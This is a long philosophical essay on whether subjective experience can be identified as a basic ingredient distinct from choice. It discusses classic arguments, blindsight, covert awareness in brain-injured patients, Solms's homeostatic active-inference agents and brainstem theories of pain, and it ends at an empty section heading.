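# Can the capacity for experience be identified as a basic ingredient, separate from choice?

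## What is being looked for, and what would count as finding it

Experience, also called phenomenal consciousness or subjective experience, is what a system has when there is something it is like to be that system. A person has it when they feel a toothache or look at the sky, and few people think that a brick has it. Philosophers have long asked how experience relates to the physical world, and neuroscientists now study the question too. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025), in *Consciousness science*, cite a review that found over 200 distinct approaches to explaining experience. Some of these approaches include a claim about a basic ingredient, a property that separates systems that feel something from those that don't.

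On each turn, a simple draughts program lists the legal moves, scores each one and makes the move with the highest score. This is choice in its simplest form, selecting one of several available actions by comparing them, whether or not the chooser feels anything. A hypothetical creature, by contrast, has a dull ache and nothing else. It has no limbs, plans or options to compare, and the ache never leads it to do anything. It is hard to picture this creature without also imagining that it wants the ache to stop, and nature may contain nothing like it, but the description doesn't seem to contradict itself. A programmer could write out what the draughts program has in a few pages of code, but it is less clear how to describe what the aching creature has.

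A theorist who claims that the capacity for experience is a basic ingredient must either name a property that can be defined without mentioning experience or accept experience itself as fundamental, as physicists accept electric charge. The property must be present exactly when experience is. It must also be something that richer experiences, such as hearing a tune or missing a friend, can be built from.

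### Experience and access

Nagel (1974), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, gave the definition of experience that most of the later literature uses. An organism has experience if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism. Nagel's example was a bat, which navigates by echolocation. A human who imagines hanging upside down in an attic learns at most what it would be like for a human to behave like a bat. Nagel thought there was a fact about what sonar is like for the bat, even if no human can form the concepts to state it. The definition does not refer to intelligence, language or behaviour, and he held that animals with no beliefs about their experiences still have them.

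The everyday word "consciousness" covers more than this. Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, separated two of its meanings. Phenomenal consciousness is experience in Nagel's sense. Block admitted that he could not define it without circularity and could only point to it as what we have when we see, hear, smell, taste or feel pain. A state is access-conscious when its content is ready to serve as a premise in reasoning and to guide action and speech rationally. Block did not require speech, because he wanted to allow that chimpanzees have such states. A creature that chooses by reasoning needs access to whatever it reasons about, but access isn't quite choice, since a creature can have information available and do nothing with it.

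Block imagined two systems of his own. One is a robot that runs the same computations as a person, but on a silicon brain that does not support experience. The other is an animal that still feels although brain damage has destroyed its centres of reasoning and rational control. He claimed only that such cases are conceptually possible, and he called the robot case very controversial. In a more everyday example, someone deep in conversation realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside for some time. Block thought the person experienced the noise all along and gained access to it at noon. A critic could reply that the noise was available for use the whole time and the person hadn't attended to it.

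Even if the two concepts differ, they may refer to the same thing. Block (1996), in *How Not To Find the Neural Correlate of Consciousness*, compared them to the concepts of water and H2O, which both refer to the same substance.

### What makes a property computational

A computation is a rule-governed change of states. The rule for getting from the current state and the input to the next state defines the computation, whatever the states are made of. Block's *What is functionalism* illustrates this with a machine that tracks whether it has received an odd or an even number of 1s. The machine has two states, S1 and S2, and begins in S1.

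| Current state | Input 1 | Input 0 |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | output "Odd", go to S2 | output "Even", stay in S1 |
| S2 | output "Even", go to S1 | output "Odd", stay in S2 |

Given the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, the machine outputs "Odd", "Odd", "Even", "Odd". Mathematically, the table is a pair of functions. One maps the current state and input to an output, and the other maps them to the next state. Each cell specifies what the machine would do in that state with that input, even if that combination never occurs. Philosophers call these facts the machine's counterfactual structure. A music box that would play the same four words whatever the input would not be detecting parity, even if those words happened to be right.

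The table doesn't require silicon or nerve cells, so the machine could be an electrical relay or a clerk turning over a coin. MIT's *24.09 Minds and Machines*, a course handout, makes the same point with a mousetrap, which can be made of any material as long as it traps mice. A physical property, however, can be lost through a change that leaves the computation intact. Francis Crick and Christof Koch proposed in 1990 that synchronised oscillations of nerve cells, at 35 to 75 hertz, are the basis of experience. Slowing a 40-hertz oscillation tenfold would take it out of that range, whereas the parity detector would still carry out the same computation at a tenth of the speed.

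The draughts program is a much larger table of the same sort. This is why we seem to have already identified the basic ingredient in choice, at least in outline: listing the options, scoring them and taking the best.

### A successful identification

Temperature in a gas shows what success looks like for a physical property. Take N molecules in a box of volume V. Each molecule that bounces off a wall gives it a push, and Newton's laws allow one to add the pushes up into a pressure, p:

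pV = (2/3) × N × (mean kinetic energy of a molecule)

Measurements on thin gases gave a second equation for the same quantity:

pV = NkT

Here T is the temperature above absolute zero and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Setting the two right-hand sides equal gives

mean kinetic energy = (3/2) × kT

where the energy is that of movement from place to place, leaving out spin and vibration. At 300 kelvin, a warm room, it comes to about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules per molecule. The familiar behaviour of temperature then follows. Double T in a sealed rigid box and the pressure doubles. Put a hot gas in contact with a cold one and collisions pass energy, on average, from the faster molecules to the slower until the means are equal.

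Levine (1983), in *Materialism and Qualia*, explained why an identity of this kind leaves no explanatory gap. Before anyone knew about molecules, people thought of heat as whatever expands the mercury in thermometers, makes some gases rise and causes sensations of warmth. Once physicists had shown how moving molecules do those things, there was nothing more about heat to understand. Physicists treat the sensation of warmth itself as an effect that heat has on human observers, and leave it for someone else to explain.

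### Why experience resists the same treatment

When we explain experience itself, we can't set the sensation aside as something that belongs to the observer. Nagel made this point in terms of points of view. A Martian without sight could come to understand lightning, because lightning is more than the way it looks to us, and a scientist understands it better by leaving the human viewpoint behind. But leaving the bat's viewpoint behind also leaves out what it is like to be a bat. Nagel did not conclude that physicalism, the view that the world is entirely physical, is false. He thought it may be true but that we have no idea how it could be, much as an early Greek philosopher would have no idea how matter could be energy.

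The worry is much older than Nagel. In his *Monadology* of 1714, Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagined a machine that thinks and perceives, enlarged until a visitor could walk into it as if into a mill. The visitor would find parts pushing one another and nothing to explain a perception. Physicalists reply that the visitor is standing too close. Someone walking among the gears of a mechanical calculator would not see addition either, yet the calculator adds. This reply works if the visitor only looks around, but it is weaker if he has a complete plan of the machine. He could work out from a calculator's plan that it adds, but it is far from clear that any plan would let him work out that Leibniz's machine feels.

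Levine called this the explanatory gap. If pain is the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre and the stock example in this literature, that identity would explain how pain warns us of damage and makes us pull away. It would not explain why the firing feels like that, or like anything. A physicalist can answer that the identity might hold even though it looks like a coincidence, and Nagel suggested why it looks that way. We imagine a pain by putting ourselves into a state that resembles it, and we imagine a brain state by picturing how it would appear from outside. Since the two acts of imagination are independent, any feeling will seem separable from any brain state, even the one it is identical to. Levine held that the gap does not show materialism to be false, but he drew a second consequence from it that matters to any search for the ingredient. Aliens might behave as we do when hurt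 but have hydraulic "D-valves" where we have C-fibres. The human data fit both the hypothesis that pain is C-fibre firing and the hypothesis that it is C-fibre firing *or* D-valve opening, and it is unclear what other evidence could decide between them.

Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, turned the gap into an argument against physicalism. Mary has lived in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about the world, including everything that happens in people's brains when they look at tomatoes. Jackson argued that when she comes out and sees something red, she learns something about the experiences other people had all along. Since she already knew every physical fact about those people, he concluded that some facts about them are not physical. The intuition is common outside philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* reports a survey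 in which 82 per cent of respondents said that Mary in her room would not know what it is like to see red.

David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow replied that Mary gains abilities, such as imagining and recognising red, but learns no new fact. Jackson answered that Mary might wonder, on sceptical grounds, whether other people's experiences are like hers, and that she would not then be wondering about her abilities. Most physicalists say instead that she meets an old fact in a new way. Similarly, John may know that John is in Amsterdam, forget that he is John, and later find out "I am in Amsterdam" without learning any new fact about who is where. Jackson eventually changed sides, and in *Postscript on Qualia* he saw no reason to hold that Mary learns something new about how things are. The dispute continued, and *Frank Jackson, Latter Day Physicalist*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, puts the number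 of papers on Mary at more than a thousand.

A zombie, in philosophy, is a physical duplicate of a human being that has no experience. Few philosophers, if any, think that zombies exist. The zombie argument against physicalism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* sets it out, needs only that they are conceivable and that whatever is conceivable is possible. If zombies are possible, then the physical facts do not determine the facts about experience, and physicalism is false. Some physicalists deny that zombies are conceivable. Daniel Dennett thinks that people who claim to conceive of them have not imagined them thoroughly enough. Others grant that reasoning alone cannot rule zombies out but deny that this makes them possible, since reasoning alone cannot rule out water without H2O either, and water without H2O is impossible.

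Chalmers (1995) named the hard problem in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, which separates it from the "easy" problems. These include explaining how a system discriminates stimuli, reports its own states, focuses attention and deliberately controls its behaviour. Explaining any of these means finding a mechanism that does the job, even if that takes a century. Choice is therefore one of the easy problems. The hard problem is why doing these jobs comes with any experience at all, and Chalmers argued that popular extra ingredients such as chaos theory and quantum mechanics do not answer it. The standard physicalist reply is that the gap lies between our concepts, not in the world. Chalmers rejects this reply, but adds that even if it is right, the principles linking physics to experience cannot be derived from physics, so a theory has to take them as basic.

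This last dispute matters less than it seems for judging a claimed discovery, because both sides need to find the same property. A physicalist who says that some property is present exactly when experience is present will usually mean that the property *is* experience, while Chalmers would mean that a law of nature ties the two together. The search can therefore begin without deciding whether zombies are possible. The arguments do rule out a shortcut that Chalmers complained of, in which an author opens with the mystery of experience, explains report or attention, and declares the mystery solved.

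### Four kinds of answer

Some theorists hold that the ingredient is a computation. If so, any system that performs the right computation feels something, whatever it is made of. Others look to a physical structure or process, such as Crick and Koch's neural oscillations or, in integrated information theory, the way a system's parts act on one another. On these views, a machine that performed the same computation without the required structure or process would feel nothing.

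Chalmers takes experience itself as fundamental, alongside mass, charge and space-time, and adds laws that connect it to physical processes. He follows the precedent of Maxwell and other nineteenth-century physicists, who stopped trying to derive electromagnetism from mechanics and treated charge as fundamental. Panpsychists go further and hold that some basic physical things have experience.

The remaining answer is that there is nothing separate to find. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering compares asking whether a digital mind is really conscious to asking whether a rock that people eat from is really a table. We can know everything about the rock and still have to decide whether to call it a table. Illusionists hold that experience, as philosophers describe it, only seems to exist.

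### Five checks on a candidate

Anyone who proposes an ingredient should be able to answer these questions about it.

1. Is the candidate distinct from choice? A mechanism that makes information available for reasoning and action may be all there is to access and still be missing from the aching creature, or present in a robot that feels nothing.
2. Is it in the system, and not only in our description of it? Call a pendulum's left side S1 and its right side S2, count every swing as an input of 1, and the pendulum becomes a parity detector of a sort. The labels did most of the work there. A mind's experience can't depend on how an onlooker chooses to label its parts.
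3. Does it fix where one subject ends and another begins? A subject is whatever has an experience, considered as one thing with a boundary. Temperature would fail here: half a box of gas at 300 kelvin is also at 300 kelvin, and nothing about the number picks out the box over the half. Block mentions the suggestion that each hemisphere of a brain might have experiences of its own, and a candidate ought to settle such cases.
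4. Can it build richer experiences? Chalmers asks a theory to specify which systems have experiences and also what sort of experience each one has. A property that is simply on or off says nothing about the difference between the smell of ammonia and the sound of a clarinet.
5. Could evidence count against it? The equation for temperature could have failed at the first careful measurement. Levine's D-valves show how hard it is to put a theory of experience at similar risk, and researchers have not often tried. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth cite an analysis of the experimental literature in which only 15 per cent of experiments ended up challenging a theory, and only 7 per cent were designed in advance to test more than one.

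## Telling experience apart from choice

A robot lawnmower with a weak battery can keep mowing or return to its charger. Its designer has given each possible outcome a probability and a value.

| Action | Outcome | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | finishes the lawn now | 0.70 | 10 |
| Carry on | battery dies on the grass | 0.30 | −20 |
| Recharge | finishes the lawn later | 0.95 | 6 |
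| Recharge | rain stops the job | 0.05 | 0 |

To find the expected value of an action, the mower multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

EV(a) = Σ P(o | a) × V(o)

where a is the action and o runs over its possible outcomes. Carrying on comes to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1. Recharging comes to 0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × 0 = 5.7. The mower takes the action with the higher total, so it recharges. The rule also fixes what the mower would do on other days. If p is the chance that the battery dies, carrying on is worth 10 − 30p, which beats 5.7 whenever p is below about 0.14.

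That fully specifies a choice. Any cheap processor can do this sum, though some authors argue that genuine choice is a quantum property.

The specification doesn't include feeling, and we can't infer it from the values, even though −20 resembles a pain and 10 a pleasure. If the designer adds 30 to every value, no outcome has a negative value, but the totals become 31 and 35.7 and the mower still recharges. A mower that enjoyed every outcome to some degree, one that suffered in all of them and one that felt nothing could all follow the same rule.

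We can describe choice without describing experience, but that doesn't show that one can occur without the other. A geometer can define a triangle with three equal sides without mentioning its angles, yet every such triangle has three equal angles. To find out whether experience and choice are linked in the same way, we need cases in which one is present and the other is missing.

### Choice without reported experience

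In 1974 Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues described a patient, D.B., who had lost part of his visual cortex to surgery and reported seeing nothing in much of the left half of his visual field. When they flashed a light there and asked him to guess where it had been, he pointed close to the right place. He could also tell vertical lines from horizontal ones and an X from an O, though he insisted he was only guessing. Weiskrantz called this blindsight. A later patient, T.N., had lost the visual cortex on both sides to strokes, yet he walked down a cluttered corridor without bumping into anything.

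The blog post *Blindsight explained and conscious perception* (SelfAwarePatterns, 2019) gives the most common explanation of blindsight. Most fibres of the optic nerve lead to the visual cortex through the thalamus, but about 10 per cent go to the superior colliculus, in the upper brainstem. The images that form there are blurry and colourless, and people have no conscious access to them. They mostly drive eye movements and low-level shifts of attention. On this account, some of this information still reaches the parts of the brain used to decide what to do in blindsight.

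If D.B. had no experience of the light, he chose between answers on the basis of something he did not experience. But in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, Ian Phillips (2021) argues that blindsight patients such as D.B. do have faint, abnormal visual experience and are too cautious to call it seeing. A hypothetical example shows how much caution could affect their reports. Suppose that a blank screen produces visual evidence averaging 0 on some internal scale and a flash produces evidence averaging 1.5, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A patient who says "I saw it" only when the evidence is above 3 will deny seeing 93 per cent of the flashes. If an experimenter instead asks which of two intervals contained the flash, the same patient can pick the interval with more evidence and be right about 86 per cent of the time.

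Morten Overgaard and colleagues (2008) found some support for this reading. They let a blindsight patient rate the clarity of her experience on a four-point scale instead of answering yes or no, and her accuracy rose with her ratings. But caution doesn't seem to explain everything. Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey (1997) tested another patient, G.Y., using a measure of sensitivity designed to be independent of caution. Even on this measure, he was more sensitive when he chose between two intervals than when he said yes or no. Sighted volunteers looking at very faint stimuli showed no such difference. Researchers have not settled the dispute.

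Even on the traditional reading, D.B. lacked only an experience of the light. He was awake, heard the questions, and presumably experienced making guesses that felt baseless. Blindsight may therefore show that information can guide a choice without entering experience, but it can't show that a system with no experience at all can choose. The mower would be a clearer example if it really feels nothing, but nobody has a measurement that would confirm this.

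### Experience without action

For the opposite case, Galen Strawson's *Mental Reality* (1994) describes the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures that stand rooted to the ground on another planet. They have sensations and thoughts, and they hope for some kinds of weather and dread others. They have no bodily means of doing anything and no disposition to behave in one way rather than another. Strawson aimed the example at philosophers who held that having a mind consists partly in behaviour or dispositions to behave.

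An imagined case can show at most that an idea is coherent. The Weather Watcher case also separates experience only from bodily behaviour, not from choice, because someone can choose entirely in their head. A Weather Watcher who decides to think about yesterday's clouds instead of today's has selected one of several available actions. The creature that feels only a dull ache can't do even that, but no one has ever observed such a creature.

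The nearest real cases are people with severe brain injuries. Patients in a vegetative state open their eyes and have cycles of sleep and waking, but show no sign of awareness at the bedside. For *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State* (2006), Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned a 23-year-old woman with this diagnosis about five months after a road accident. When they asked her to imagine playing tennis, activity rose in the supplementary motor area, which is involved in planning movements, and when they asked her to imagine walking through the rooms of her house, it rose in areas that people use to find their way around. Healthy volunteers showed the same patterns. Critics suggested that the word "tennis" might have set off the activity automatically. Owen and colleagues replied that the activity lasted for thirty seconds, until they told her to rest, which is far longer than one would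 expect of an automatic reaction to a word.

Martin Monti and colleagues (2010) gave the same two tasks to 54 patients, and five of them could change their brain activity on request. One of the five was then asked six simple questions about his life, and used one kind of imagery for yes and the other for no. He answered five of the six correctly.

Yelena Bodien and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, measured how common this is. They combined data on 353 adults from six centres. Each patient had a bedside examination and a test of command-following using functional MRI, EEG (which records electrical activity through the scalp), or both. Of the 241 patients who made no visible response to commands, 60 (25 per cent) responded on functional MRI or EEG. Of the 112 who did respond visibly, only 43 (38 per cent) also responded on functional MRI or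 EEG.

Covertly aware patients pass the test because they choose, so they are not examples of experience without choice. They understand an instruction, decide to comply and hold an image in mind. Monti's patient also picked one of two images depending on the answer he wanted to give. Someone who had experiences but could not follow an instruction, or did not care to, would fail. The test also misses most people who can follow instructions, as the 38 per cent figure shows, so failing it is weak evidence that a patient feels nothing. Every established method of finding experience in another person relies on something the person does, if only in imagination, so none of them would detect a being that felt but never chose.

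Most people already think of the two capacities as separate. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner (2007) collected about 2,400 online surveys in which people compared thirteen characters in pairs, including a baby, a frog, a robot, a dead woman and God. Each survey asked about a single capacity, such as feeling pain or exercising self-control. Two dimensions accounted for nearly all the variation in the answers. The researchers called them Experience, which included hunger, fear, pain and pleasure, and Agency, which included self-control, planning and memory. Respondents gave the baby a great deal of Experience and little Agency, God the reverse, and the robot some Agency and almost no Experience. These results are evidence only of how people attribute minds. Respondents also rated a man in a persistent vegetative state low on both dimensions, but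 brain scans suggest that this rating would be wrong for some patients with that diagnosis.

### Feeling as the basis of choice

Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist at the University of Cape Town, thinks it is a mistake to separate experience from choice, at least for the kind of choice animals make when no instinct fits the situation. In *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026) begin with homeostasis, the process by which living things keep themselves within the limits they can survive. A human body needs to stay at about 36.5 to 37.5 °C, and when it overheats, it sweats without any decision. Breathing is usually automatic too. But in a burning building, where the air has too much carbon dioxide and too little oxygen, reflexive breathing no longer solves the problem, and the animal has no evolved response to that particular building.

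An animal that could only try things at random would usually die, but one that could register how well each attempt was going would have a chance to change its mind in time. Solms and colleagues hold that to feel is to register this. Rising carbon dioxide feels bad, falling carbon dioxide feels good, and the animal keeps doing whatever feels better. They call feeling "the formal basis of *choice*" and think it evolved for this reason. On their view, these feelings, which psychologists call affects, are the most basic form of experience, and perception and thought become conscious only to serve them.

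Solms and colleagues argue that an animal can't just add its needs together. Suppose it scores 8 out of 10 for overheating and 8 out of 10 for suffocation. If it treated these as a total of 16 out of 20, it could improve the total by moving away from the flames and ignoring the lack of oxygen, and it would suffocate. It has to treat the needs as different in kind. It also has to rank them, because it can't attend to them all at once, and the ranking depends on what it can do at the time. A lecturer with a filling bladder, for example, may notice it only when the lecture ends, unless the need becomes acute. The animal feels only the need it ranks first, and its body handles the others automatically.

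The animal never knows its blood chemistry directly, so it must estimate which need is most pressing and which plan is most likely to meet it, and then check the estimate against what happens. Its confidence that it is on course to survive guides what it does. Solms and colleagues propose that the changing state of this confidence is the physical basis of affect.

They express the idea through active inference, a mathematical framework in which an agent chooses actions that it expects to lead to the observations it prefers. The agent gives each plan, written π, a score called its expected free energy. Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026), in *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation*, a paper from the same group, write it as

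G(π) = D_KL[Q(o | π) ‖ P_C(o)] + E_Q(s | π)[H[P(o | s)]]

The first term, risk, measures how far the observations the agent predicts under the plan, Q(o | π), are from the ones it prefers, P_C(o). The second term, ambiguity, is the average uncertainty about an observation, o, that would remain even if the agent knew the true state, s. A lower score, G, is better. The agent picks each plan with probability proportional to exp(−γG), where γ sets how strongly it favours the best plan.

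An agent that needs only water illustrates how confidence affects this formula. Its only internal sensor reads "fine" or "thirsty", and it prefers to see "fine" 90 per cent of the time. It believes that walking to the water gives it an 80 per cent chance of being fine, and that staying put gives it a 20 per cent chance. If the sensor is right 90 per cent of the time, the risk is about 0.10 for walking and 1.16 for staying. The ambiguity is the same for both plans and cancels out, so with γ = 1 the agent walks to the water with a probability of about 74 per cent. If the sensor is right only 60 per cent of the time, the risks become 0.39 and 0.65, and the probability of walking drops to 57 per cent. The agent's thirst and its desire for water are unchanged, but it can't tell its options apart as well.

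### The artificial agent

Solms's group has built agents of this sort, each with three competing needs. To investigate whether such an agent feels, the group chose a test from animal research called hedonic place preference. In a straw poll at a 2024 conference in Kathmandu, participants working on non-human consciousness picked it as the single test that gave the most convincing evidence of such consciousness. An experimenter gives an animal a drug such as cocaine in one part of its enclosure and later checks whether the animal spends more time there, as zebrafish do. Cocaine meets no nutritional need and zebrafish did not evolve to seek it, so many scientists infer that they like how it feels.

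In the equivalent test for the agent, Solms and colleagues would give it, in one location, the signals that had reliably come before the relief of a need, but withhold the relief. They predict that the agent would return to that location because it would wrongly infer that its need was about to be met. They report no trials of this prediction. They also think that passing the test would prove little by itself. An agent with accurate knowledge of its own body would notice the missing nutrition and leave. They call this agent a zombie because it would have no felt uncertainty. But a different zombie, with a faulty sensor that registered the drug as food, would pass the test and then run out of fuel. They conclude that the argument has to rest on the mechanism behind the behaviour.

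The group tested how well the mechanism works in *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026). They placed an agent on a grid of 36 squares with food and water. It grew hungrier and thirstier at every step, and standing in water used up its air. A fourth internal signal carried no information and served as a control. The agent had a fixed amount of precision to divide among the four signals. A uniform agent read each signal correctly 65 per cent of the time. An attentive agent raised this to 90 per cent for the need it believed most urgent, which lowered it to about 57 per cent for each of the other signals.

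Across eleven layouts, the attentive agent survived 41 per cent of its trials and the uniform agent 20 per cent. A third agent, which sharpened the signal for its least urgent need, did worse than the uniform one, so the benefit came from attending to the right need and not just from uneven attention. When the researchers kept the sharpened signal for perception but withheld it from the planner, the attentive agent lost about half of its advantage, so part of the benefit came from planning.

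*Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* compared this mechanism with one in which the agent's signals stay equally clear, but thirst makes it value water more and hunger makes it value food more. Any of the three needs could now kill the agent, and each episode lasted 120 steps.

| What changes as a need becomes urgent | Average share of the episode survived |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.56 |
| How much the agent values food and water | 0.67 |
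| How clearly it senses the need | 0.83 |
| Both | 0.94 |

The gain from changing values alone was uncertain on the eleven original layouts. On 72 further layouts, both mechanisms helped on average, and they helped more together.

These results are about choice. Neither experiment needed an assumption about feeling, and Grimbly and colleagues don't claim that the agent feels anything. They do point out that a model can reproduce an animal's behaviour without using the animal's mechanism, which is relevant to the place-preference test. The comparison also makes a difficulty for the theory clear. If an agent can respond to thirst either by sensing it more clearly or by wanting water more, it is uncertain which of these would be the feeling of thirst. Solms and colleagues tie affect to confidence, which suggests the clearer signal. But an agent that only comes to want water more also registers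 its need and acts on it, and the survival figures can't show that one agent feels and the other doesn't.

### From "selective" to "felt"

Solms and colleagues infer that their agent could have experiences, including an experience of choosing freely, even though its program runs the same way every time. They argue that three features of affect together amount to feeling. Affect is *valenced*, since a shortage of oxygen is bad for the animal but not for the universe, and they count this as a limited kind of subjectivity. It is *qualitative*, since needs differ in kind, as weight differs from height. It is also *selective*, since only the most pressing need gets priority.

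Solms and colleagues add a boundary, which they describe as a Markov blanket, between the agent's internal model and the world outside it, including the agent's own body. The two sides influence each other only through the agent's senses and actions. The simulator sends the agent noisy readings, and the agent sends back actions. The agent therefore has to infer its own condition and may get it wrong. Solms and colleagues say that such a system infers valenced states from its own perspective, so there must be something it is like to be that system.

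We can test this step on an improved lawnmower that regulates its charge, the temperature of its motor and the sharpness of its blades. A flat battery is bad only for the mower. Its needs differ in kind, because sharpening the blades will not cool the motor. It deals with the most urgent need first. It cannot measure its charge directly, so it estimates it from a voltage reading, with a margin of error that affects what it does next. If its voltage sensor drifts, it may keep returning to a charger that no longer works. All four descriptions are true of the mower in the sense that Solms and colleagues give them, but none seems to settle whether the mower feels anything.

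The argument seems to rely on two senses of "subjective". An estimate can be subjective in that it belongs to one system, is relative to that system's interests and may be mistaken, whereas an ache is subjective in that someone feels it. Solms and colleagues establish subjectivity in the first sense, but their argument needs the second. "Qualitative" is ambiguous in a similar way. A spreadsheet keeps weight and height in separate columns, and they differ in kind, but this gives us no reason to think there is something it is like to be the spreadsheet.

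Solms and colleagues reply, among other things, that the mower's goals belong to its owner, while their agent has something at stake because its errors can end its existence. They draw the same contrast with large language models, whose mistakes don't affect their survival. This is a real difference between designs, but it is easy to remove. An engineer could program a mower to delete its own software when the battery dies, and it would be odd if that change made the mower able to feel. Those who think a living body matters, such as the neuroscientist Anil Seth, would say that neither this mower nor the agent has enough at stake.

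Another reply is that pleasure and pain differ from colours. You might go on behaving as before if someone swapped your experiences of red and green, but you would soon make fatal choices if someone swapped your pleasure and pain. Solms and colleagues conclude that explaining how feeling works could explain experience in a way that explaining vision could not. They report that Thomas Nagel has come to a similar view, regards affect as the most promising place to start, and accepts that an "affective zombie" is logically impossible. I expect many readers to share some of this intuition, since it is hard to imagine being in agony and not minding. But the swap starts with a creature that already feels. Solms and colleagues concede in a footnote that it shows only what a conscious affect must be like, not whether a given affect is conscious.

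They could also drop the argument and assert an identity, as physicists did with temperature and the motion of molecules. Feeling would then be the same thing as prioritised uncertainty about one's own needs. That would be a proper and fairly exact candidate for the basic ingredient. By their own account, the simplest system to have it would be an agent that has been pushed away from its preferred state and must infer its condition under uncertainty.

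It is less clear whether such an agent would need to choose anything. An agent can infer its own condition without having options. But Solms and colleagues locate affect in the agent's confidence that it can do something about its needs, and an agent with no plans to compare has no such confidence to gain or lose. If this confidence is essential to feeling, then a creature that aches and can do nothing is impossible, and experience is not a separate ingredient from choice. If it isn't essential, then feeling can exist without choice even on Solms's theory, and its usefulness for choosing explains why it evolved but not what it is.

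### Pain and the brainstem

Neuroscientists Marshall Devor in Jerusalem and Mark Baron at Harvard also treat feeling as older than thought, but they argue from anatomy. They propose that the most basic form of experience arises in the brainstem, the stalk that joins the brain to the spinal cord. Most theories place experience in the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Dolan (2026) reports on their paper, published in *The Neuroscientist*, in *Neuroscientists propose a surprising new home for consciousness*.

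Their main clue is that surgeons can make people see flashes or hear sounds by stimulating the right part of the cortex with an electrode, but can almost never make them feel pain. Baron and Devor's earlier paper, *Might pain be experienced in the brainstem* (2022), added that epileptic seizures rarely begin with a painful sensation, and also drew on the effects of damage to the cortex. Dolan describes a patient who could still feel pain fully despite having lost much of the tissue that researchers associate with it. The brainstem seems to matter much more. In a 2001 experiment on rats, led by Devor, a minute dose of anaesthetic in one small part of the brainstem produced a state like general anaesthesia.

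Solms has used similar evidence. *The “Id” Knows More than the “Ego” Admits* (2012), which he wrote with Jaak Panksepp, cites observations by the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleague Herbert Jasper. They found that removing large areas of cortex from patients under local anaesthetic did not interrupt their consciousness, whereas damage to the upper brainstem ended it at once.

The evidence from stimulation is weaker than it first appears. A review, *The Perception and Endogenous Modulation of Pain* (2012), cites studies in which electrodes in the posterior insula, a fold deep inside the cortex, caused pain in particular parts of the body. Patients described it as burning, stinging or crushing. Laure Mazzola and colleagues (2012) looked at 4,160 stimulations across the cortex in 164 patients and found that only 1.4 per cent were painful, which fits "almost never". But the painful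 sites were concentrated in and around the posterior insula, which Penfield's surface electrodes could hardly reach. Pain may also depend on a pattern of activity across many areas, which a single electrode is poorly suited to produce.

The evidence from the rats and the brainstem injuries also has a rival explanation. Neuroscientists have traditionally thought that the brainstem keeps the cortex awake and that the cortex does the experiencing, as Starr (2026) explains in *We May Have Been Looking For The Origin of Consciousness*. On this view, disabling the brainstem could stop experience even though the brainstem doesn't produce it, just as unplugging a television stops the picture. To answer this, Devor and Baron need subjects who have a working brainstem and almost no cortex. Children born with hydranencephaly, who are missing most of the upper brain, may respond to familiar people, show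 preferences and behave in ways that look like joy or pain. Starr adds that behaviour alone can't establish experience. The children's preferences also can't separate experience from choice, because a system that chose without feeling would show preferences too.

Devor and Baron borrow Ned Block's terms but seem to divide them differently. In Dolan's account, access consciousness consists of the particular sights, sounds and memories that a person is aware of, and phenomenal consciousness is the "me inside" that remains when the eyes are closed and the ears covered. Block, however, counts the look of a red tomato as phenomenal. If Devor and Baron are right about the brainstem, they may have located the sense of being present, or pain, while colours and sounds depend on the cortex. Blindsight also suggests this. D.B.'s superior colliculus, which is part of the brainstem, was presumably still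 receiving signals from his eyes, yet he said he saw nothing.

Knowing where experience arises in the brain also isn't enough to identify it as an ingredient. Devor and Baron suggest that the relevant structure computes raw sentience and acts as a gatekeeper for attention. To judge whether that computation is the ingredient, we would need to know what the structure computes and whether the same computation would be enough for experience in a machine. Their account of why pain evolved also ties it closely to action. *Pain and the evolutionary origins of subjective experience* (2025) proposes that raw consciousness began with pain, whose message, fight or flee, is available at the first connection in the central nervous system. An animal with that message has two options from the start. However, a hand pulls back from a hot stove before the burn begins to hurt, so at least the quickest response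 to damage doesn't depend on the feeling.

### Why the one who feels is the one who acts

When you decide to pick up a cup, the person who decides and the person who feels its warmth seem to be the same. In *Minimal Set of Questions for Theories of Consciousness*, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026) list seven things that any theory of consciousness should explain. One is why the subject who has experiences is also the one who initiates actions, a question they think many theories have neglected.

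If feeling is how an agent keeps track of its own choices, as Solms proposes, then a single process does both, and it is no coincidence that the same thing feels and chooses. This is harder to explain if experience is a separate ingredient. Nothing in the mower's calculation requires whatever feels, if anything does, to have the same boundary as whatever chooses. One brain might contain one thing that chooses and several that feel, or something that feels but doesn't choose.

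Ohmura and Kuniyoshi find it simpler to suppose that the subject really is what initiates the action than that it only believes it does because the brain represents it that way. They also reject an inner observer who has the experiences and gives the orders, since we would then have to ask why the observer's own feeling and acting coincide.

Ohmura and Kuniyoshi point out that doctors suspect a neurological disorder when the subject of experience and the initiator of action no longer coincide, which they take as evidence that the coincidence matters. The same evidence can also support treating experience as separate from choice. In alien hand syndrome, a patient's hand may undo buttons that the patient has just done up, and the patient feels the hand move but denies moving it. This report would make no sense if the subject and the initiator were identical by definition. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi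 leave these cases aside as atypical, but a theory that makes experience a separate ingredient could start with them. It would have to explain why the boundary of what feels normally matches the boundary of what chooses, and what has gone wrong in these patients.

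## Deciding whether there is anything separate to find

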